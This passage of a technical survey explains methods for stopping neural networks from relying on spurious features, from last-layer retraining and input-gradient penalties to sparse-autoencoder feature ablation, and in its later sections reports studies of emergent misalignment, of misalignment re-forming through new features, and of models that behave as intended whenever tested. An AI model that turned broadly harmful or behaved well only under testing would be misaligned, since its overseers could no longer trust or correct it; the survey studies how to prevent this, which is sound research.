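The third step is logistic regression with a penalty that favors dropping irrelevant features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat this step ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights. DFR scored 92.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, and needed group labels only for the validation set.

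They also tested directly whether networks represent the bird. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the birds stood on a plain grey background. With a 100% correlation in training, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. So even a network trained without any pictures of ducks in woods could recognise a duck on a plain background. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so they may have learned a lot about birds before training on Waterbirds.

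Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that join a digit to a second picture, with the digit as the spurious feature. When the digit always matched the answer, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered the core feature well if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It didn't do so reliably if the second picture was a photograph of a car or a truck, which is much more complex than a digit. When just 1% of the training images broke the pattern, a new last layer could recover the cars and trucks too.

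LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model has the same two cases. When exceptions are vanishingly rare, a new last layer would have almost no signal to use. When they are more common, it could give more weight to the neurons that learned the signal and less to the others. LaBonte and Muthukumar take this as support for the assumption behind DFR.

Some cases fall in between. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network can compute a core feature and then discard it before the last layer. They fit the new classifier to features from all layers and report clear gains in worst-group accuracy. In another of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of images by shape when shape and texture disagreed. Retraining its last layer on images without their original texture raised this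 to 34.0%, but a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. At least for texture, retraining the last layer achieved only a small part of the gain from training the whole network.

### Does the retraining or the balance do the work?

Some follow-up studies found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data were no better balanced than the old, which suggested that retraining might itself remove shortcuts. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of rare to common examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in each stage. Retraining generally helped only when the second stage was better balanced than the first. The retrained network's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained from the start on data with the same balance. They also traced earlier gains to hidden differences in balance. For example, one method gives more weight to examples the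 first model does badly on, and these tend to come from the rare groups.

In the Waterbirds validation set, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background, so that set contains more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. DFR trains its last layer on the validation set, so some of its success on this benchmark probably comes from new examples that separate bird from background, which amounts to adding data on a small scale.

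The data for the last layer should also be new to the network, because the network may have memorised its training examples. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results with held-out data than with reused training data. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) presents a method based on this, which uses one part of the training set for the early layers and another for the last layer.

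Equal groups aren't always best, either. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

### When the rare groups are small or empty

All these methods assume that someone knows the spurious feature and that the rare groups contain some examples. Most published tests make the second assumption easy to meet. Sagawa and colleagues warned that a validation set as skewed as the training set would make it harder to choose settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested group DRO and DFR with little data and the same strong correlation in the training and validation sets. So few rare examples were left that choosing settings became unreliable. The study also tested inferring the group labels automatically from the parts of each image the model relied on, but this worked poorly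 for complex features and very small groups. Methods that used explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR.

Even with correct labels, a few examples may not represent their group. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that the problem gets worse with several spurious features, because each one divides the groups further. Suppose each feature disagrees with the answer in 5% of images, independently of the others. With two features, we would expect both to disagree with the answer in about three of the training set's 1,113 waterbird images. With three features, the expected number of images where all three disagree is 0.14.

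When the correlation is total, two of the four Waterbirds groups are empty. The weighted loss is then

q₁ × (loss on landbirds on land) + q₂ × (loss on waterbirds on water)

A classifier can bring both terms to zero using only the bird or only the background. No choice of q₁ and q₂ favours one over the other, and neither does minimising the larger of the two losses. Upsampling has no photographs with a misleading background to copy. The first model in Just Train Twice may make mistakes, but none of them can be on such a photograph. DFR can still work if the network happens to represent the bird, but the balanced examples for its last layer have to come from outside this training set. These methods fall short because every waterbird now has the label "water" and every landbird the label "land", so the background label duplicates the answer and contains no information about which part of the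 photograph is the background.

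## Naming a feature by marking the irrelevant part of each input

A *mask* supplies the information that a background label lacks. It is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 on every pixel that should not affect the answer and a 0 everywhere else. For a photograph of a duck on a lake, the 1s cover the lake. A developer can use masks to train the network so that the marked pixels have little effect on its answer. This can work even if every waterbird in the training set is on water.

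### Penalising the input gradient

To penalise a network for using the lake, the training procedure needs a measure of how much the lake affects the network's output. Ross and colleagues use the *input gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. In a linear model, this is the pixel's weight. In a neural network, it also depends on the rest of the image, so the same pixel can matter in one photograph and not in another.

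Input gradients are quick to compute, which makes it practical to explain every training image at every step. On a laptop, computing the input gradient for one small image of a digit took 45 millionths of a second, compared with about 1.5 seconds for LIME, a popular explanation method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results.

The loss has three terms:

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
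| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk | Low probability on the correct class |
| Right reasons | λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² | Sensitivity to marked pixels |
| Weight penalty | λ₂ Σ_i θ_i² | Large weights |

Here n indexes the examples, k the classes and d the pixels. The label y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability, A_nd is the mask and θ is the network's weights. The first and third terms are standard. The second sums the squared input gradients at the marked pixels. Unmarked pixels add nothing to it because their mask value is zero, so a developer can leave most images unmarked.

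Ross and colleagues use the gradient of the log probabilities because it worked best in practice, and a two-class example suggests why. Suppose a model's score for "waterbird" puts a weight of 2 on the background, and the resulting probability is p. The gradient of p with respect to the background is 2p(1 − p), which is only 0.02 when p is 0.99. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is 2(1 − 2p), which is −1.96 at the same p. A model that confidently relied on the background would therefore incur almost no penalty if the gradient of p were used, but a large one with the gradient of the log probabilities.

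The gradient penalty has a clear target because the gradients on the lake should always be zero. Rewarding the network for large gradients on the duck instead is harder, since nobody knows how large they should be. Small changes to an obvious duck should barely affect a good network's output, so its gradients there should be small too. Rewarding attention to the duck also doesn't stop a network from using the lake. Friedrich and colleagues tested a reward method on pictures of clothing with a grey square in one corner that revealed the answer. It scored 58.2%, no better than ordinary training (58.3%), while the gradient penalty scored 89.4%. On digits with the same kind of square, however, the reward method did nearly as well as the penalty.

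The penalty needs no domain-specific editing rules and tolerates imprecise masks better than deletion does. If the mask for the lake also covers the duck's feet, deleting the marked pixels removes the feet, but a soft penalty still lets the network use them if they improve accuracy enough. Incomplete masks can also work. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only the top half of each grey square on the digits, the gradient penalty raised test accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete marks.

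The penalty's strength, λ₁, is hard to choose when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the penalty outweighed the first term and the network did no better than chance. Unlike Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting, this rule doesn't require a validation set with group labels.

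### How well the penalty works, and how many marks it takes

The main test is Decoy MNIST, a version of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits in which each image has a four-by-four grey square in a random corner. In training, the square's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the square alone identifies the digit. In testing, the shade is random. Ross and colleagues' small network scored 96% on ordinary MNIST but 55% on Decoy MNIST. With masks marking the squares and the gradient penalty, its accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST. Friedrich and colleagues got a similar result with a different network, whose accuracy rose from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same score it got when trained without the squares. The shortcut holds for every training image in this dataset, so methods that reweight groups would have no exceptions to give more weight.

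The penalty also worked on a table of numbers. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set alone predicted the answer. An ordinary network's score fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network penalised for using those measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

Marking images takes time, so the number of marks needed matters. In the five-by-five-pixel task described earlier, switching the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule took about 1,000 marked examples (5% of the data). With fewer marks or a weaker penalty, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules. But 50 marked examples were enough if every batch included some. With batches of 256, 50 marks spread randomly across about 20,000 examples would leave roughly half the batches with none,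 and updates from those batches could push the network back towards the corner rule. Friedrich and colleagues also found that a few dozen marks were enough on their decoy datasets.

Marking part of an input as irrelevant can reduce or increase the number of labelled examples a model needs, depending on which features remain for it to use. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of nearly 10,000. When they marked only the corners, the network initially needed more examples than it did without any marks, probably because the top-row rule is harder to learn. The three top-row pixels can have different colours in 24 ways, while the four corners can share a colour in only 4.

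These tests are easy in the important respect that the shortcut occupies a few known pixels or columns containing nothing else useful, and the masks cover it exactly.

### When the shortcut is not in a separate place

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) retells a story about a father who teaches his son what sports cars are by pointing them out from a motorway bridge. The son concludes that sports cars are red cars. A mask would be a poor way to correct him, because the colour is on the same pixels as the car. Explanations can be ambiguous in the same way. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a heat map highlighting a red sports car doesn't show whether the model is using the presence of a car, the type of car or its colour.

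*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) addresses part of this problem with a penalty based on *contextual decomposition*, which works layer by layer to split a network's output into the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and the contribution of everything else. If a layer computes 3a + 2b and the chosen group is a, the group's part is 3a and the rest is 2b. Layers that do more than add need further rules for dividing their output. The final score for each class is β + γ, where β is the group's contribution and γ is the rest. The training loss then includes λ × |β − target|, with a target of zero for an irrelevant group.

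Because the developer chooses the group, the penalty can apply to individual pixels but not to combinations of them. Rieger and colleagues used this on digits where each class had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in testing. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so they penalised the contributions of randomly chosen single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while with the gradient penalty it stayed at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network learned something about shape, but it still classified digits poorly.

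Contextual decomposition can also take less computation and memory. Training on a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition is computed during the network's normal forward pass, and a developer can use it to adjust only the last few layers of an existing network. On Decoy MNIST, where the gradient penalty already works, contextual decomposition was less accurate (97.2% against 99.0%).

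The gains from penalising contextual decomposition may not always come from the marks. As a check, Friedrich and colleagues marked parts of the image that contained neither the digit nor the grey square. Such marks shouldn't help, because they carry no useful information. Yet with them the contextual decomposition penalty still raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 17.8 points, almost as much as with correct marks (18.2). The gradient penalty raised it by only 3.3 points with the misplaced marks. At least on this task, most of the benefit of penalising contextual decomposition seems to come from some general effect of the penalty.

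Real skin-cancer images are a harder test. In a widely used collection, about half the benign images and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Rieger and colleagues used software to mark the patches by finding regions whose colour was unlike skin, so people didn't have to mark them by hand. On test images without patches, the contextual decomposition penalty raised the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct, from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.59, so marking the patches worked only slightly better than removing those images. The gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, though memory limits prevented a thorough search for good settings.

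Others have had less success on these images. Friedrich and colleagues found that none of six methods improved accuracy on a later version of the collection, although the networks' heat maps highlighted the patches less. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, trained a smaller network from scratch. The gradient penalty raised its accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered its accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Contextual decomposition produced a similar trade-off. The results varied a lot between runs, but neither method clearly improved the classifier, since it missed more cancers with both.

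### Correcting the explanations in a loop

Most datasets don't come with masks, and someone who marks images in advance has to guess what the network will misuse. (Ross and colleagues' find-another-explanation method can suggest candidates by penalising whatever earlier models relied on.) *Explanatory interactive learning* instead has a person respond to what the network actually does. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, set out the loop as follows:

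1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Select another example, often one the model is unsure about.
3. Compute the model's answer and an explanation, such as a heat map of the pixels it relied on.
4. Show all three to a person, who corrects the answer if it is wrong and marks any part of the explanation that is irrelevant.
5. Turn the marks into a mask for the penalty, or into edited copies of the example with the marked parts changed.
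6. Add the result to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

If the answer and the explanation are both right, the person has nothing to do. If the answer is wrong, Schramowski and colleagues ask only for the correct label. The loop is mainly for cases where the answer is right but the explanation is wrong. Asking for a label can't help there, because it would only confirm the model's prediction. Teso and colleagues argue that the loop greatly reduces the work of marking, because people only need to correct the model's mistakes.

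Schramowski and colleagues' main example is a study of disease in sugar beet. They photographed discs of healthy and infected leaf on agar, a nutrient gel, with a camera that records many more wavelengths than the eye can see. A network told the two apart with 99% accuracy, which seemed too high for such a hard task. Heat maps showed that it was identifying infected leaves from the agar, whose reflectance differed between the two sets of samples. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and this judgment was recorded as a mask of the leaf tissue in each image. The researchers then retrained the network with a gradient penalty, applied not to the raw pixels but to the last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse map of larger visual patterns.

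Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%, as one would expect if the agar had been helping. A more informative test replaced the background with a uniform value. When that value was the average of the whole training images, the original network scored 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one scored 82%. When it was the average of the background alone, they scored 81% and 87%. The size of the improvement therefore depends a lot on how one removes the shortcut at test time. On ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. Those photographs lack the wavelengths that the corrected network mainly used, so the network had less real evidence of disease to use instead.

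The biologist gave a single rule that applied to every image, and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. The study is therefore better evidence that the penalty works than that the interactive loop does. It still shows how an expert can spot a shortcut from heat maps and name it with one rule.

The loop also depends on the explanations being accurate. Friedrich and colleagues trained a network on Decoy MNIST with the gradient penalty, then measured how much of the grey square different heat maps highlighted. Input-gradient maps highlighted none of it, while LIME's maps still highlighted 32%, down from 60%. The network's test accuracy suggests that it no longer depended much on the square, so LIME may have been wrong. Even so, a blank gradient map is weak evidence that the penalty worked, because the penalty directly trains gradient maps to be blank on the square.

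### A zero gradient at the training points

The main technical objection to the gradient penalty is that it constrains the model only near the training examples. The gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in an input, but a developer usually cares about large ones, such as replacing a lake with a forest. A function can have a gradient of zero at every training point and still change a great deal between them.

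Suppose the background were a single number g, equal to +1 for water and −1 for land in every training photograph. A model that outputs (3g − g³)/2, with positive outputs meaning "waterbird", would give +1 on water and −1 on land, so it would classify by background alone. Its gradient with respect to g, (3 − 3g²)/2, is zero at both values. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the model uses only the feature that the penalty is supposed to exclude.

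Heo and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a plane. The label should depend only on a point's horizontal position, so the ideal class boundary is a vertical line. They trained a three-layer network with a penalty on the gradient in the vertical direction. The boundary was nearly vertical around the training points but curved overall, so moving a point straight up or down could still change its predicted class. Adding a strong penalty on the network's weights straightened the boundary. A network needs large weights for its output to bend sharply, so if the weights are small and the output is flat at the training points, it must also be fairly flat between them.

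Two mathematical results support this. The first concerns Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth functions to data. When the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, the lower bound on how much the output can still change with that feature is small only if the fitted functions are very smooth. The second concerns a two-layer neural network, for which the corresponding bound grows with the squared size of the weights and with the size of the change to the input.

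Smoothness also reduces sensitivity to the core features. Heo and colleagues built a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy filled half the image and swapped sides with the digit at random. The gradient penalty raised average accuracy from 15.1% to 72.5%, well short of the near-complete recovery on the original. The network's gradients on the decoy were tiny, with a median size of 0.0023, but its gradients on the digit were also small. The typical ratio between the two was 0.26, so the penalty had suppressed much of the network's response to the digit along with its response to the decoy. On a set of ordinary photographs with marked irrelevant regions, the penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%.

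The objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. On the original Decoy MNIST, the penalty removed nearly all the harm caused by a small square without measurable loss of accuracy, so the network must have been flat enough in practice. The problem grows when the irrelevant region is large and every part of it predicts the answer, as with a lake. To address this, Heo and colleagues also train on altered versions of the marked region, but this requires the edited inputs that Ross and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

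The same limitation applies to the person checking the explanations. Teso and colleagues note that explanations of individual predictions don't show how a model behaves on inputs very different from those inspected. A biologist who checks fifty heat maps learns what the network relies on for those fifty leaves and similar ones, but a different background could still change its answers.

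## Naming a concept inside the network and removing it

A mask can't separate the colour of a sports car from its shape, but the network may represent the two separately. A developer who finds the part of the computation that represents colour can remove it before later layers use it. Researchers have mostly tried this with language models, where an unwanted concept such as malice often isn't confined to a particular part of the text.

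### How a concept can be a direction

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 5,120 numbers. A single number rarely corresponds to a concept a person would recognise, but a weighted sum of them sometimes does. The weights form a *direction*, a vector v of length 1, and the dot product x·v measures how much of the concept the activations x contain.

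*Ablation* replaces x with x − (x·v)v. For example, if x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and subtracting 2v leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. A later layer that computes this dot product therefore gets zero for any text, while the part of x at right angles to v is unchanged.

Two techniques are common for finding directions that a person can interpret. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most. A person then reads the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction and tries to work out what it represents. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of features:

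x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises this error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ(x), which keeps most features at zero for any given token. Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as activations. Crowdworkers found these features significantly easier to interpret than the network's individual neurons. But the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can read or selectively remove a concept that exists only in the error.

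### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used these features to remove a shortcut from a text classifier. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies. In the training set all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), works as follows:

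1. Train a classifier on the ambiguous biographies, using the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M.
2. List the autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy.
3. Have a person read each listed feature and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Ablate the marked features.
5. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still missing.

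The direct way to do the second step is to set each feature to zero and measure how much the loss rises. That is slow with so many features, so Marks and colleagues estimate the rise from gradients. If a feature's activation is 2 and the loss changes by −0.3 for each unit of activation, setting the feature to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. Because the loss isn't linear, they use gradients at ten points between the current activation and zero.

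This gave a list of 67 features. To interpret them, the researchers looked at the passages in a large general text collection that activated each feature most, and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

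| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on ambiguous biographies | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would agree with it about 50% of the time. SHIFT therefore came close to what balanced data would have achieved, without using any labelled biography of a male nurse or a female professor. Choosing the features by human judgment also worked better than choosing them with balanced data. When Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. Ablating 55 individual neurons chosen in the same way gave 41.5%.

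### How much the biographies test shows

The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this test is too easy. It reports that deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies, then training a classifier on the remaining text, gave 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group. That is as good as SHIFT with retraining, and it needs no autoencoder. The classifier read an earlier layer than the one Marks and colleagues used, and accuracy on their layer was 86.5%. Ten of the 55 features were in the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model uses any context. Ablating only those ten gave 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 58.5% for the other 45.

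According to the post, this doesn't show that SHIFT is a bad method. But a mask over a short list of words would have been enough here. The biographies can't be used to test the harder and more interesting case, where the model has to infer the concept from context.

SHIFT also depends on the autoencoder having the right features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) repeated the experiment with only 4,096 of an autoencoder's 32,768 features. Worst-group accuracy after ablation was 48.6%, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. Further training of the reduced autoencoder on text resembling the biographies raised these figures to 78.8% and 88.5%. Muhamed and colleagues chose the features to ablate using the balanced data, so the low accuracy came from missing features, not human misjudgment.

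Some later work used other tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, added product reviews and had a language model judge the features. They found that newer types of autoencoder can do well at a single layer, where Marks and colleagues had needed many. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved a clinical text model's predictions. A control that blocked the same number of features related to mortality made them worse, so the benefit came from the choice of features rather than from blocking itself. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ablated features in Gemma-2-9B, a larger model, and reduced its race and gender stereotypes about professions without impairing its ability to recognise demographics from names. At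 least in some cases, then, ablation can reduce a model's use of a concept in one task without removing its knowledge of the concept.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

SHIFT starts from a finished classifier. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) removes concepts while the model is learning, so that the model has to fit the examples in some other way. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, describe the procedure:

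1. Find candidate directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder. For PCA, this means fine-tuning the model once in the ordinary way and analysing how its activations differ from the original model's.
2. Interpret the candidates and choose the unwanted ones.
3. Fine-tune while projecting the chosen directions out of the activations, which also blocks the gradients that would flow through them.

The first step uses only the fine-tuning data or the fine-tuned model's replies to generic chat prompts, so it needs no examples of the failure the developer wants to prevent. After training, the model runs with nothing ablated.

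A two-feature linear model shows why the effect can outlast the ablation. Suppose a core feature c and a spurious feature s both equal the answer in every example, and the model's weights on them start at zero. If s is set to zero during training, its weight doesn't affect the output and so stays at zero, while the weight on c rises to 1. When s is restored at test time, it still has no effect on the output. Ablation during training thus prevents the model from starting to rely on s, but it doesn't remove existing reliance. If the weight on s had started at 0.5, it would have stayed at 0.5.

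The main test was emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on code with security flaws. kh4dien and colleagues found directions that were active on text about crime, violence or secrets, and ablated them during fine-tuning. Ablating directions found with PCA reduced misaligned answers about 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B, and the models could still write insecure code. Ablating autoencoder features also reduced misaligned answers, but by less.

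To check whether the ablation simply made the models learn less, the researchers compared CAFT with training on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than ordinary models that wrote equally insecure code. Directions that a person had chosen also worked better than random or top-ranked ones. These are good controls, but they don't entirely rule out that CAFT limits how far anything the model learns generalises. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a method that indiscriminately limits generalisation will look good when the wanted behaviour is narrow. Their tests therefore pair an unwanted trait with a wanted one that should also generalise, such as answering in French. On average over nine such setups, CAFT did worse than the best methods.

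kh4dien and colleagues also tried two kinds of multiple-choice task with a spurious correlation in every training example. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, while stereotypes about professions pointed to the same answer. In the other, each prompt contained two questions with two sets of answers, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. When the correlation was reversed at test time, ordinary fine-tuning usually failed. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, this time with autoencoder features doing better than PCA.

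The method failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns. The researchers had trouble isolating features for these two related grammatical concepts, so they couldn't remove one and leave the other. The distinctions developers care about most may be just as fine. Interpreting the directions also takes a lot of human work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from only two models, and that the autoencoder version needs a new autoencoder and new human interpretation for each model.

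kh4dien and colleagues don't claim that CAFT is the best solution to these tasks. For emergent misalignment, they think training on examples of good behaviour would probably work better. They propose CAFT for cases where such data are unavailable, for instance because a model behaves as intended whenever anyone tests it. Even then, CAFT doesn't force the model to learn the intended rule. The ablated concept might leak through other directions, or the model might learn a different unintended rule that nobody thought of.

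### When the wanted behaviour goes too

CAFT's models kept writing insecure code, but an unwanted trait can't always be separated so well from the rest of what a model learns. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same replies under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. Since only the description changed, differences in the activations had to come from it.

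Projecting out these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf cautions that both scores come from the same ratings of how aligned the answers were, so the second drop isn't an independent finding. Still, giving reckless advice in one field is plausibly an instance of the general trait, in which case removing the trait would also remove the advice. Insecure code may be easier to separate from malice because people also write it by accident.

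The timing of the ablation matters a lot. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and projected the directions out only when it generated answers, misalignment fell by 36%. Editing them out of the finished model's weights worked no better. The same small push along the directions produced misaligned behaviour in both the edited and unedited models, and about 97% of the relevant signal had re-formed in the part of the activations that the edit was meant to clear.

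### Removing the activations or blocking the gradients

During training, CAFT changes the activations and blocks gradients. A reader commenting on *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* pointed out that changing the activations may have an unintended effect, because zero isn't a neutral value for a direction. Suppose positive values mean misalignment and the model's activations normally average −2. Setting them to zero then pushes the model towards misalignment. With that push, the model can fit the training examples while learning less bad behaviour, and the push disappears when training ends. CAFT might then work by supplying the unwanted trait during training, which is almost the opposite of its stated purpose.

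The CAFT researchers tested this by separating the effects in their two models. In the first model, changing the activations while letting gradients through worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the second, this did nothing, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. The researchers also pushed activations along the same directions during training, and the results were consistent with the reader's hypothesis. Pushing the same way as the ablation reduced misalignment in the first model, and pushing the opposite way reduced it in the second. The second model is therefore better evidence that blocking a concept can keep a model from learning to use it. The researchers say they are still unsure why blocking gradients was enough in only one of the models.

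### What a network can still recover

Researchers study whether removing directions really removes a concept in a separate literature on *concept erasure*, much of which is about deleting attributes like gender or race. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the main linear methods. *Iterative nullspace projection* trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier succeeds. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) reaches the same goal while changing the activations as little as possible. It guarantees that no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations and always gives the same output.

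That guarantee is limited because later layers of a network aren't linear. Suppose the activations are two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is whether they have the same sign. Neither number is correlated with the concept, so the guarantee already holds and LEACE would remove nothing. A two-layer network could still compute the concept perfectly from the two numbers.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that nonlinear classifiers can still recover concepts that existing methods try to erase, and that erasing more of a concept tends to remove more useful information. The trade-off is milder in more capable models, whose activations keep concepts better separated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) finds that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions. *Principled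 Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods erase more in practice but have no formal guarantees. It proves a guarantee for its own method, but full erasure depends on assumptions, among other things that the activations are reconstructed perfectly.

Correlated concepts are a separate problem that better erasure can't solve. Avitan (2026), in *MANCE*, warns that erasing one concept risks damaging others correlated with it, and tries to limit the damage by keeping the edited activations similar to natural ones. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) makes the converse point that keeping the information needed for a task may mean keeping some information about the concept. If gender matches profession in 95% of biographies, knowing the profession is enough to guess the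 gender with 95% accuracy. If they match in every biography, removing all information about gender from those biographies also removes all information about profession.

An erasure method fitted only to SHIFT's ambiguous biographies would therefore have to remove the information needed for the task. SHIFT can avoid this because its features and their interpretations come from general text, where the two concepts often appear separately.

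### Misalignment that comes back

For a developer, what matters is less whether some classifier could recover an erased concept than whether training will find a way to use it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this with a penalty instead of a projection. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that fine-tuning on bad financial advice had made misaligned, and looked for autoencoder features that differed. They kept 20 features that could induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding this term to the loss for each feature that rises with misalignment:

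λ × max(0, activation now − activation in the original model)²

The penalty applies only when fine-tuning strengthens the feature or, for features that fall with misalignment, weakens it. With one pass through the data, the strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one gave a similar reduction with little incoherence. A weaker penalty on the same 20 features reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of harmful fine-tuning data, with only a 4% loss in the narrow behaviour.

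With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this, so the model wasn't just rebuilding the trait after the penalised layer. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, which means the signal was already present there. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search, they found new features in the same layer that could steer the model towards misalignment. Penalising both the original and new features kept misalignment consistently lower.

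The first 20 features were therefore an incomplete list, and with longer training the model learned misalignment through features that were not on it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu detected this because they had test questions that revealed misalignment. CAFT is meant for cases where developers have no such questions, so the same failure could go unnoticed.

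## Supplying the unwanted trait during training so that it is not learned

Concept ablation fine-tuning may have worked in one model because the ablation pushed activations towards misalignment during training. Several methods deliberately push a model towards an unwanted trait in this way. The developer adds something that already produces the trait, trains the model on examples that contain it, and then removes the addition. Training changes the weights only as far as this reduces the loss, so if the addition already accounts for the unwanted part of the answers, there is less pressure on the weights that the developer keeps to learn it. The developer still has to name the trait in order to produce it during training.

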